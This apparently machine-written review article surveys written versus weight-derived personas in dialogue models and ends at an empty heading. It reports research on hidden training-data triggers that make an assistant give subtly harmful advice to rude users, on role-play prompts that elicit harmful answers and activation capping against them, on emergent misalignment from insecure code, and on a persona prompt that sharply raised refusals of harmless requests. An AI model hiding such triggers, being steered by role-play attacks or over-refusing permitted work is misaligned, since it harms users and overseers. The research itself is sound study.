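# Written personas and personas drawn from model weights: predictability and control in dialogue models

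## What explicit and implicit personas are

A dialogue model is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Customer-service bots, companion apps and general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude all depend on one. Such a program nearly always comes across to users as somebody, with a manner of speaking, opinions and sometimes a job and a past. Researchers call this presented identity the model's persona. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, defined it as the character that an artificial agent plays in conversation, made up of background facts, language behaviour and style of interaction. Other authors write "personality" or "profile" for much the same thing. Sutcliffe (2024), in *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots*, treats all three words as interchangeable because they are used so loosely.

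Most dialogue models today are large language models. A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is. It writes by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The likelihoods it computes depend on its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe two phases of training in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In pre-training, the network learns to continue books, news articles, code and forum threads, and to do that well it has to model the people who appear in them. In post-training, the developer trains the network further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. The result is a default persona, the character users meet when nobody has asked for a different one.

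A designer who wants a different persona usually writes a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. This leaves the weights unchanged. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reprints a current example, a file called SOUL.md that sets an agent's persona, tone and limits and is added to the system prompt at the start of each session. One line of the default version tells the agent to have opinions. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of file and notes that users can inspect it, edit it and track its changes with standard tools.

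An explicit persona is one that someone has written down. An implicit persona comes from the model's weights and shows in its behaviour, but no text describes it. Suppose a designer wants a bookstore clerk and writes two facts: "I work in a bookstore" and "I do not care about fashion". When a user asks about the clerk's work, the answer is in the text. The text doesn't mention siblings, so if the user asks whether the clerk has any, the answer comes from the weights.

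### Where the distinction comes from

In the survey, Sutcliffe calls a persona explicit if a specific data structure or feature defines the personality, a test credited to a 2019 paper by Zheng and others. The definition can be a handful of descriptive sentences ("I am an artist", "I have four children") or a table of attributes and values, such as gender: male, or favourite food: fish and chips. A persona is implicit if the developer instead trains a model on one person's blog posts, or on a character's lines from a television series, and the personality is whatever the model learns from them.

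Early implicit personas were vectors, or fixed-length lists of numbers, that represented individual speakers. Li and colleagues used them to address inconsistent answers in the conversation models of the time. A model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation generated "Los Angeles" when asked where it lived, "Madrid" when asked for its city and "England" when asked for its country. Such a model produces the most likely reply across everyone in its training data, and those people live in different places. Li and colleagues therefore gave each speaker a vector, and the network computed each next word from its own running state, the previous word and the speaker's vector.

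The network learned these vectors from about 24.7 million short exchanges by 74,003 Twitter users, with no labels for age or country. When it mispredicted a word a user had written, training adjusted that user's vector and the network's other weights to predict the word better. Users who wrote alike ended up with similar vectors. If one British-sounding user had mentioned living in the UK, the model could therefore answer similarly for another user whose vector was close, even if nobody had ever asked that user where they lived.

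The gains were modest. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, fell from 47.2 to 42.2. Human judges who compared pairs of answers found the model with vectors more consistent in 56.7% of the cases that were not ties. In the sample answers that Li and colleagues print, one speaker lives in London, England, and gives 18 as their age both times they are asked. Another lives in Jakarta but comes from England, and is majoring in business but studied psychology in college. A designer could not have told from the vectors which of the two would answer consistently.

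To build the bookstore clerk with this method, the designer would have needed a Twitter user who worked in a bookstore, talked about it, and had taken part in at least 60 exchanges over six months. Removing the clerk's indifference to fashion would have meant finding a different user.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Dialogue Generation with Diversified Traits*, objected that it was unclear how a speaker vector captured personality or how anyone could interpret it, and that each speaker had to supply a great deal of dialogue. They instead represented a speaker by key-value pairs, such as gender: female and location: Guangdong, and called these personas "more explicit, straight-forward, and interpretable". They also ran an early test of whether the labels affected the replies. The model answered the same posts under different values of a trait, and a separate classifier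 guessed the value from batches of twenty replies. For gender, the guess matched the label 77.1% of the time, against 50.2% for a model with no persona, which is about chance. For location, with ten possible regions, the figures were 22.2% and 10.2%. Classifier error explains some of the low location score, since the classifier reached only 62% on location even with human-written text, but the labels, though easy to read, evidently did not fully control the replies.

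### The argument of 2023

Kane and Schubert (2023), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, carried the complaint over to large language models. Such models can take on many personas from information implicit in their weights, but the results are "often unpredictable, opaque to dialogue designers, and prone to hallucination". Many practical applications need a persona that the developer has specified. So, they argued, the persona should exist in an explicit form that the system can draw on when it generates a reply. (Their own version stores a character's habitual activities as structured records called event schemas.)

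That sentence contains three criticisms, and each can be true without the others. A persona is opaque if a designer can't easily find out what is in it before any conversation starts. The clerk's two facts take a few seconds to read, whereas finding out what a model's weights hold takes either a long series of questions or instruments that examine its internal state. A persona is unpredictable if the designer can't tell how it will answer. An opaque persona can still be predictable. Someone who has put the same question to a default assistant a thousand times knows roughly what it will answer, but may have no idea why. Conversely, the clerk's persona is easy to read but gives no clue to the answer about siblings.

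With an explicit persona, a reply is a hallucination if the written specification doesn't support it, as when the clerk mentions two sisters, or contradicts it, as when the clerk claims to work in a bank. An implicit persona has no specification to check against, so a hallucination there is a reply that conflicts with an earlier reply or with the world. Marks and colleagues describe a case of conflict with the world, in which a Claude model running a vending machine promised a customer a delivery by hand and described the blazer and tie it was supposedly wearing.

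Kane and Schubert cite only one paper, *You Truly Understand What I Need* (2023), for the claim that implicit personas lead to hallucination, and it does not quite support that claim. The paper criticizes systems that add outside knowledge or a personal profile to a language model but fail to consider the two together, so the invented details it describes can occur even with a written profile. Kane and Schubert did not compare implicit and written personas themselves, since every model they tested had a written persona in its prompt. In 2023, the case against implicit personas was therefore a plausible premise that still needed experiments, with a different one for each charge.

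### Measuring predictability and controllability

The simplest test of predictability is to ask the same question twice. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) asked persona agents ten basic questions, such as "Do you have any children?", and later repeated them. An agent that reports two children the first time and none the second fails that item. In one version, they repeated the questions in a new session so that nothing said earlier could influence the answers. Five groups of personas that relied on prompts or on retrieval (selecting stored facts relevant to the current question and adding them to the prompt) gave matching answers 79% to 92% of the time. Two groups that relied on fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights, did so 59% and 31% of the time. The figure for Character.ai, a commercial service that does not publish its prompts, was 55%.

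These results favor written personas, but model quality varied along with the kind of persona. All five prompted groups ran on the same strong model, Gemini 3 Flash, while the fine-tuned groups ran on their own models. Random word choice does not explain the fine-tuned groups' poor scores. When Kim and colleagues made the models always choose the most likely next word and shuffled the order of the questions, the two fine-tuned groups dropped further, to 40% and 15%.

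A finer method splits up the variation in the answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of GPT-5-mini, separates stable differences between personas from differences in one persona's answers when the same question is repeated. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested written personas with low, moderate or high scores on an ADHD index across 50 runs. The choice of persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in the models' self-ratings and 89.5% of the variation in observers' ratings. These figures are high, but they depend on how much the personas differ, and with levels this far apart, even considerable noise is small by comparison.

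A designer also wants answers to be predictable as well as stable. If the clerk mentions two sisters in all fifty runs, the answer is stable, but nobody could have predicted it from the two facts. A test therefore needs some questions that the persona description answers, like the one about the clerk's work, and some that it does not, like the one about siblings. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026) includes both kinds in its test of a simulated client.

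Controllability calls for an edit. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, give it an exact form. The model must choose between two answers, A and B. For a question q and a persona prompt P, its leaning towards A is

z(q, P) = log p(A | q, P) − log p(B | q, P),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. Now take two prompts, P₁ and P₂, that differ in exactly one attribute. The effect of that attribute on the question is

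d = z(q, P₁) − z(q, P₂).

A d of zero means the attribute made no difference to the answer, and values further from zero mean it had a larger effect. Suppose P₁ is the clerk's prompt and P₂ is the same prompt with "bookstore" replaced by "bakery". Then d should be large and positive for the question of whether the clerk spends the day among books (A) or bread (B), and close to zero for the question about siblings.

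Zhou and colleagues measured such effects for 57 attributes in open models of 7 to 9 billion weights, and concluded that they can be "predictable without being portable". In the OLMo-3 model, a rule for how training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect helped predict answers to new questions. Rules from other models added little, and rewording the prompt made an earlier rule less useful. A designer who knows what an edit does in one model will probably have to measure it again in another.

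An edit should also leave everything else unchanged. Researchers who change single facts in a model's weights already score the two requirements separately. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) reports one score for whether the model gives the new fact when prompted and another for whether unrelated facts stay stable. The same two scores suit a written persona. After the bakery edit, the clerk's answers about work should change, while those about fashion and family should not. An edit may still affect unrelated behaviour. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that irrelevant details in a persona prompt, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered task performance, even in the largest models.

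### Two ends of a range

No persona is purely written, so the contrast between written personas and personas from the weights is a convenient simplification. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, write a model's distribution over replies as π_θ(y | x, c), where y is the reply, x the user's question, c the system prompt and θ the weights. A designer can leave c blank, and the persona then comes from θ alone. When c contains a written persona, the reply still depends on θ, because the weights determine how the model responds to that persona. Zheng and colleagues noted in 2019 that their model used its explicit traits in an implicit, learned way.

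The weights influence how a model expresses a written persona. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao et al., 2026) studied which Big Five personality traits came across in dialogue when the prompt specified their levels. Neuroticism mostly followed the written instruction. Openness depended heavily on the model's role in the dialogue, and conscientiousness and agreeableness on the style of expression. Role and style produced distinct impressions of personality even when the prompt specified no traits, so a persona can have a temperament that its designer never wrote. The default persona can also show through. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was given a written role and then asked whether it was a large language model. It replied that it was one, "but I'm also an engineer".

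Some personas are hard to classify as explicit or implicit. Marks and colleagues mention that an early way to get an assistant from a model that had only been pre-trained was to put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. A designer can read and edit those conversations, but they show the persona without describing it, so the scheme would count as implicit by Sutcliffe's test. The bookstore clerk is partly both, explicit about work and implicit about family. If the designer adds a third fact, "I have two sisters", the persona has an explicit answer about siblings, but the sisters' names are still unspecified.

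## How a persona arises from a model's weights

If a user asks the bookstore clerk for the two sisters' names, the model can invent them because pre-training taught it a great deal about people who have sisters and how they talk. A persona from the weights starts from that knowledge, before any developer has decided what the assistant should be like.

### From many speakers to one assistant

Marks and colleagues illustrate the first stage with a short story that a base model (a network fresh from pre-training) helped write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. She doesn't know that David wants the job too, and at the end he gives her a lukewarm reference. To assign that ending a high probability, the network must represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, calls this kind of prediction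 contextual inference. The model infers from the text so far what sort of source produced it and continues accordingly.

According to the persona selection model, a language model can already simulate many real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training refines one character, the Assistant, from among them. Users then mostly interact with that character. Training on a reply y to an input x should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply, so one can predict the effect of the training by asking what that character is like. Marks and colleagues named this view but credit it to earlier writers.

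In its strictest form this is Bayes' rule. If k is a character and P(k) is how plausible it was beforehand that the Assistant is k, then

P(k | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, k) · P(k).

Suppose a malicious programmer is fifty times as likely as a conscientious one to leave a security hole in code when the user hasn't asked for one. A training example with such a hole then multiplies by fifty the odds that the Assistant is malicious. If the user did ask for insecure code, both programmers would supply it, so the example hardly changes the odds.

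Several experiments that Marks and colleagues collect fit this pattern. Models trained to slip insecure code into ordinary programming answers began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. A model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian form is somewhat too strong for the evidence as a whole. But it fits these odd cases, and it is hard to see what else would connect archaic bird names with an outdated number of states.

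A model continues to infer who is speaking after training. Fine-tuning on a few harmless facts about a historical figure, none of which identifies the person on its own, can lead a model to answer questions about ethics or everyday life as that person might. Berczi, Kim and colleagues argue in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* that examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. According to *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a model playing a requested role internally gathers clues about the character, combines them into a stable intention and turns that intention into words. If the requested character is too weak, the default assistant is still noticeable in the model's responses.

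The persona selection model may be incomplete. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a problem about dice (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the outcome the Assistant would prefer a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to come from the user. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a network can have goals apart from those of the characters it simulates. If it can, even a complete description of the persona would fail to predict some of the model's behaviour.

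### Persona directions in pre-training

The persona selection model implies that the material for personas exists before post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues tested this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), using OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published weights from many points in training.

Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes a text. One layer's activations form a long vector, and a trait such as sycophancy often corresponds to a direction in the space of such vectors. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* introduced the name "persona vectors" for these directions, which researchers use to steer models.

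At each of 17 checkpoints, Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character called Alex, once as evil and once as harmless, and had the model continue texts about what Alex would do (on finding a neighbour's wallet, for instance). Another model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended trait. They averaged the activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

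v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless).

To check that v represented evil, the researchers added a scaled copy of it to the activations while the model answered neutral prompts, and measured how much more evil the answers became. They did the same for sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may have existed earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The trait of evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens (word pieces), while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

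Directions from these early checkpoints also steered the post-trained model. This is surprising because the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions changed throughout pre-training but evidently kept enough of their meaning to work. Post-training mostly changed how strongly the model expressed the traits. The stage that trains a model on preferred and rejected replies weakened evil and sycophancy the most.

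Other work has similar findings. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotional content in the activations of both base and post-trained models. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* reports that models already contain groups of weights specialized for particular personas, with distinct activation patterns that researchers can identify from small sets of examples.

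The evidence for an early origin is good, but it covers only traits, not other parts of a persona such as a character's home town or sisters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four traits in two fairly small models, and the effects were uneven. In one test on evil, the unsteered model scored 1.5 out of 100, and steering added between 7 and 22 points depending on the format of the text, though scores varied between answers by more than the average gain. In the second model, Apertus 8B, directions for evil taken from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect after post-training.

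### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* looks at whole characters, and asks where the default persona lies among them. The researchers listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They put 240 questions to every version, which gave 1,200 replies per role, and discarded replies that did not express the role. Averaging the activations over the remaining replies gave a vector for each role. They also collected replies to the same questions from the model in its normal state. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

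v = ā(default) − mean of r₁, r₂, …, rₙ,

where ā(default) is the average activation of the default persona and each r is the vector of a role that the model fully took on.

To check whether the axis captured the main way the roles differed, the researchers looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most, without specifying which persona was the default. In all three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), that direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and it closely matched the Assistant Axis. The default persona was extreme on this direction, lying only 0.03 from the end on a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles. It was fairly ordinary on the next nine directions, where it lay between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

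Much of this structure exists before post-training. When the researchers steered two base models along the axis, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists and consultants, and less often with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have built on the persona of a helpful human professional and added, among other things, the knowledge of being an AI.

The default persona can also shift during a conversation. The researchers ran 100 simulated conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns and another model playing the user. Coding and writing conversations kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from that end, regardless of which of three models played the user.

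This drift depends less on the length of the conversation than one might expect. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A model can also move back toward the assistant's range. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of an information broker for insider traders and gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the assistant's range and then refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs.

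Distance from the assistant end is loosely correlated with the risk of harmful answers. In Qwen, the correlation between a reply's position and the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To hold a model near its default, the researchers used what they call activation capping. At chosen layers they replaced the activations h by

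h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations point towards the assistant, and τ is a minimum. If the value falls below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise nothing changes. The researchers set τ at roughly the assistant's typical value and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

They tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a role to elicit harmful answers. Without the cap, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful replies in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. At those starting rates, a quarter or more of the attacks would still succeed. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using results on these same tests, so the 60% figure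 may slightly overstate the benefit. Still, a single direction computed from role-play gave real control over an implicit persona without anyone having to describe it in writing.

### Causes that a designer would not see

A designer often has only the training data and the model's replies to judge a persona by, and the training data can be a poor guide. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. No AI appears in any of them. After this training, when a user turned rude in an ordinary chat, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, on problems that the stories had not covered. It never did so with polite users, so a designer who tested it only politely would have missed the problem. A copy trained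 only on benign stories gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9% of conversations.

The researchers hid a trait even more thoroughly in stories about office work and comforting people. The helpers gave good advice on both, but the narration hinted at their feelings through body language. For example, one character's fingers stopped mid-keystroke when a spreadsheet function was mentioned. Two models removed any stories in which the narration stated a preference. After training on 4,000 of these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 66% after training on stories with the opposite body language and 43% after training on neutral stories. The preference also extended to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned.

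How much a character influenced the assistant depended on the character's personality. In one dataset, helpful characters began to talk about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters began to talk about crows. The researchers also trained models on a version with the two subjects swapped. Across both versions, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When the researchers used a system prompt to instruct the same models to be dismissive, the models showed the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters' habit.

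That reversal complicates the case for written personas. The designer had described a dismissive character and got one that habitually changed the subject to crows, which were not in the prompt. The description had triggered a habit that the weights associated with such a character.

These results are also somewhat hard to explain with the persona selection model. A story about two people isn't direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, and pre-training probably didn't supply a character who brings up crows on cue. *Story Imprinting* instead explains the transfer as pattern matching, in which an insult in a chat puts the model in an internal state similar enough to the one after an insult in a story for the same behaviour to follow. It is unclear how often this happens in commercial training. When the researchers mixed the stories from the bees-and-crows experiments into data more like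 pre-training data, the transfer to personas in a base model became much weaker.

The conversation itself can also contain hidden causes of a persona. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* reports that a model can pick up a persona from yes/no answers to nonsense questions. Radmard first gave a model a prompt that made it either safe or unsafe in one area, such as medical advice, and let it answer some questions in that area. The model then had to answer questions like "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" The two personas differed slightly in how they leaned towards yes or no. Radmard selected the questions that separated them best and put these, with the answers matching one persona, in a new conversation without a persona prompt. In most cases, answers from the unsafe persona made unsafe advice more likely than random answers to the same questions did.

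Nobody reading that conversation could tell which persona the answers came from. However, detecting the effect required a sensitive test. Radmard picked the most revealing questions and measured the probability of prepared answers instead of waiting for the model to write bad advice. The effect was also inconsistent. In Mistral Small 24B, removing the persona prompt while collecting the yes/no answers reversed the result, and Radmard has only a tentative explanation for this. In Llama 3.1 8B, only the answers collected after medical advice had a robust effect in every area. The study shows that such a channel exists, but gives little reason to think it matters much in ordinary use.

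In a more everyday example, the user's persona changes the assistant's behaviour. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defined implicit personalization as inferring a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailoring the response to it. For *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in such cues, for example a food, hobby or cultural reference. The user never named a race, gender or age, and every conversation ended with a request for five films. Cues linked to Black users and to children changed the recommendations in all five models tested, while cues linked to White users changed them in none.

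The system prompt would not have revealed this difference in treatment. The topic alone may explain part of it, since someone who mentions playground games could get children's films simply because the subject is related. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of a cue's topic from the effect of an inference about the user.

### Reading a persona from the inside

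The same study provides the best evidence against the charge of opacity. Yan and colleagues subtracted the activations for the neutral conversation from those for the conversation with cues. The larger the difference, the more the recommended films tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87. The correlation was weak in conditions where the films did not change. Someone with access to the activations could therefore detect an influence that the text does not show.

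They could also reduce it. Yan and colleagues averaged the differences for one kind of cue into a direction v and removed it while the model was running:

h′ = (I − α v vᵀ) h.

With α = 1, this removes the part of h that lies along v, and a larger α subtracts more than that. At α = 5, the share of films that a classifier associated with the relevant race fell by 9 to 13 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. On a broader measure of how far the recommendations shifted, the intervention had up to 9.2 times the effect of a written instruction to ignore demographics. In Mistral 7B, the written instruction sometimes shifted the recommendations in the wrong direction. On this task, editing the internal state therefore controlled the model better than the written instruction did.

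The method was less good at leaving other content unchanged. Yan and colleagues tried to remove one influence while preserving another in 18 settings. The targeted content fell significantly in seven of them, and the content they meant to preserve stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. In Qwen3-8B, removing the direction for race reduced age-related recommendations almost as much as race-related ones.

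Another drawback of using directions to read a persona is that researchers find only the traits they look for. To measure evil or closeness to the assistant, they first have to name the trait and collect examples of it. They would miss an aversion to spreadsheets if they had never thought of it. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which designers who rent a commercial model normally can't see.

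Some traits are harder to tell apart in a model's activations than others. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) fed three models statements typical of people with various political views, ethical theories and personality traits. The activations differed clearly only in the last third of the layers. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the ethical theories shared 17.6% of the activation vector positions that identified them, and utilitarianism and moral nihilism were among the theories that overlapped. Political views overlapped less. Because the models only read these statements, it is uncertain how well the result applies to views that a model expresses as its own.

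Biographical facts are the largest gap in what can be predicted from a model's persona directions. The directions that distinguish personas in *The Assistant Axis* account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. The rest probably reflects the content and wording of the reply, where one would expect to find details such as a home town or a sister. When the researchers told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they also steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steered the same way as a debugger, it gave its name as Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience. Researchers could reasonably expect from the axis that Qwen would claim a human life, but they could not have predicted that it would name São Paulo.

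Even the default persona seems to have some biography that nobody wrote. *Story Imprinting* reports that in September 2026, ChatGPT often answered "MIT" when asked where it would have gone to university. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on stories identical except for the name of the university on a character's cup or sweatshirt. The assistant adopted the habits of characters from elite universities in 49.6% of test conversations and those of characters from other universities in 21.7%. So the model treats the assistant as more like a Yale graduate than a graduate of Middle Tennessee State, although nobody trained it to identify with any university. The researchers had to train and question a model to find this out, and a designer who wants to know the unwritten details of a persona will likewise have to question the model.

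## How a written persona changes the model's answers

The simplest way for a designer to settle an unwritten detail is to write it into the prompt. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can only affect which of the model's existing tendencies appear in a conversation, but the effect can be large. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), language models played professionals from different groups in a clinical-trial screening task. When the prompts described the personas, a professional's group almost determined what they prioritized for review, with an association of 0.928 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Without the descriptions, the association fell to 0.063.

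A written persona can change a model's answers a lot without changing them in the way the designer wanted. Some earlier studies found that role-play prompts improved a model's reasoning, others found no consistent benefit, and one found that loosely matched personas made performance worse. In *R2A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how a single persona prompt can produce all of these results.

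### Selection and realization

Their framework builds on the persona selection model, in which training and context determine which of many possible characters the model expresses. Let x be the task, including the conversation so far, and p the written persona. The model is supposed to enter a persona state z, which is the version of the persona that applies to this task, and then to produce a reply y from that state:

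π(y | x, p) = Σ_z q(z | x, p) · P(y | x, z).

(Zhang and colleagues treat z as continuous and write an integral, which becomes this sum when the number of states is finite.) The term q, called selection, gives the probability of each state. The term P, called realization, gives the replies that the weights produce in that state. The written persona p appears only in q, so it can make a state more or less likely but can't make the model better at its job in that state.

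Now let U(x, z) be the average success on task x in state z. Expected success is the sum of q · U over the states. Subtracting its value under the default prompt p₀ from its value under p gives the effect of the written persona:

Δ(x) = Σ_z [q(z | x, p) − q(z | x, p₀)] · U(x, z).

The terms in square brackets add up to zero, since any probability that one state gains must come from the others. Which states do better depends on the task, so a written persona helps on a given task when it moves probability from states that do worse on it to states that do better, and harms when it does the reverse.

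Suppose the bookstore clerk has three possible states: answering at once (probability 0.7), asking a question first (0.2) and making small talk (0.1). Suppose the designer then adds the line "I make sure I understand what a customer wants", which lowers the probability of answering at once to 0.2 and raises that of asking a question first to 0.7. The probability of small talk stays at 0.1.

One customer wants "that book everyone is reading". Answering at once satisfies this customer 30% of the time, asking first 90% and small talk 50%. The new line raises the clerk's overall success from

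0.7 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.44

to

0.2 · 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.74.

Another customer gives an exact title and wants to know which shelf it is on. Now answering at once works 90% of the time, asking first only 40%, and small talk still 50%. The same line lowers the clerk's success from

0.7 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.4 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.76

to

0.2 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.4 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.51.

In both cases the line moved a probability of 0.5 from answering to asking. The effect was 0.5 · (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.30 with the vague customer and 0.5 · (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.25 with the precise one. A better line would move the probabilities only for vague requests. This is possible in the framework because q depends on the task as well as on the text, but the designer has to find wording that does this.

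Rewording a prompt can improve a model only so far. Zhang and colleagues divide the difference in performance between a prompted model and the best achievable one into a selection gap and a realization gap. Suppose training could raise the three success rates for the vague request to 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6. The ideal clerk would then always ask first and always succeed, a success rate 0.26 higher than that of the clerk with the new line. With the improved rates but the current mix of states, the clerk would reach 0.84. Being in the wrong state too often therefore accounts for 0.16 of the shortfall, which is the selection gap. The remaining 0.10 is the realization gap, which no rewording of the prompt could close because it comes from doing the job badly in whatever state the clerk is in.

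This framework assumes a persona state, z, that nobody has observed. Zhang and colleagues look at the model's visible behaviour, such as asking, answering or declining, which depends on both selection and realization, so their tests cannot show which of the two went wrong in a given reply. The framework also assumes that p works only through z. If z contains everything in the written persona, down to "I work in a bookstore", this assumption is true by definition and predicts very little. If z is something coarser, like a temperament, the assumption is probably false for persona facts, which a model can copy straight from the prompt. The framework is still useful because it shows that a model can give mixed results without being erratic.

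### One fixed prompt on twelve tests

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues wrote a persona they call the accountable professional, which commits to asking for missing information, admitting when a task can't be done, pointing out false premises, and holding a position until someone brings better evidence. The text also includes instructions for the opposite cases, such as to "proceed directly" if nothing is missing. They put this text before every input to Qwen3-8B, an open model, and compared the results with the same model's results without it.

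The persona improved 6 of the 12 test results and worsened the other 6. The table shows 7 of the 12, along with the results of a model that Zhang and colleagues trained to behave like the accountable professional without persona text in its prompt.

| Test | No persona | Fixed prompt | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when a request is unclear | 71.0% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Answers when a request is clear | 73.0% | 54.5% | 77.3% |
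| Identifies the missing fact in a maths problem | 34.6% | 53.1% | 55.1% |
| Spots the flaw in an unsolvable maths problem | 20.2% | 38.5% | 37.5% |
| Rejects harmless requests that look harmful (lower is better) | 21.5% | 69.5% | 43.7% |
| Rounds of opposition before giving up a position (of 5) | 2.79 | 2.52 | 3.75 |
| Follows a supplied text that contradicts common knowledge | 18.0% | 17.2% | 20.2% |

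The first two rows look much like the bookstore example. The persona made the model better at asking for missing information but worse at answering, even though the text explicitly told it to go ahead when nothing was missing. The rise in rejections is more surprising because the persona doesn't mention harmful requests. Perhaps the instruction to admit when a task can't be done made the model more likely to decline in general.

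To test whether the persona's wording was to blame, Zhang and colleagues wrote 164 variants that emphasized three of the commitments more or less strongly, and ran all 165 prompts on 672 questions. They scored two abilities separately: stepping in (by asking, declining or criticizing) when the question called for it, and doing the task when it didn't. Without a persona, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1% on stepping in and 85.7% on doing the task. With the original persona, it scored 69.2% and 70.6%. Across the variants, a higher score on one generally came with a lower score on the other. Changing the emphasis mostly changed how readily the model stepped in, whether or not the question called for it. The variants were all versions of one text, so a different kind of prompt might do better.

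The trained model scored 75.3% and 82.1%, a combination that none of the 165 prompts reached. It beat the model without a persona on ten of the twelve tests. Against the fixed prompt, it won nine, tied one and lost two. The first stage of training used descriptions of the persona, rules for when each commitment applies, and worked examples. The second stage removed the persona text and rewarded the model for choosing the right action and carrying it out well.

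The descriptions mattered even though the finished model never saw them in its prompt. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the first stage, the model went straight to an answer on 99.9% of the clear requests, but also on all of the unclear ones, where it should have asked. A model trained only on descriptions and rules became better at answering once a user had supplied the missing information (from 72.9% to 77.8%), but worse at continuing to ask when something was still missing (from 70.8% to 62.8%). The persona therefore pushed the model towards answering when it was in the training data, although the same persona had pushed it towards asking when it was in the prompt. The description didn't teach the model when to ask and when to answer in either form.

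These results favour training, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because Zhang and colleagues built their training tasks around the same four commitments that the tests measure, while the prompt was only a few lines long. Training's advantage was also smaller in a larger model, Qwen3-14B, where it improved eight results and worsened four. The fixed prompt again improved six and worsened six.

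### How far one edit spreads

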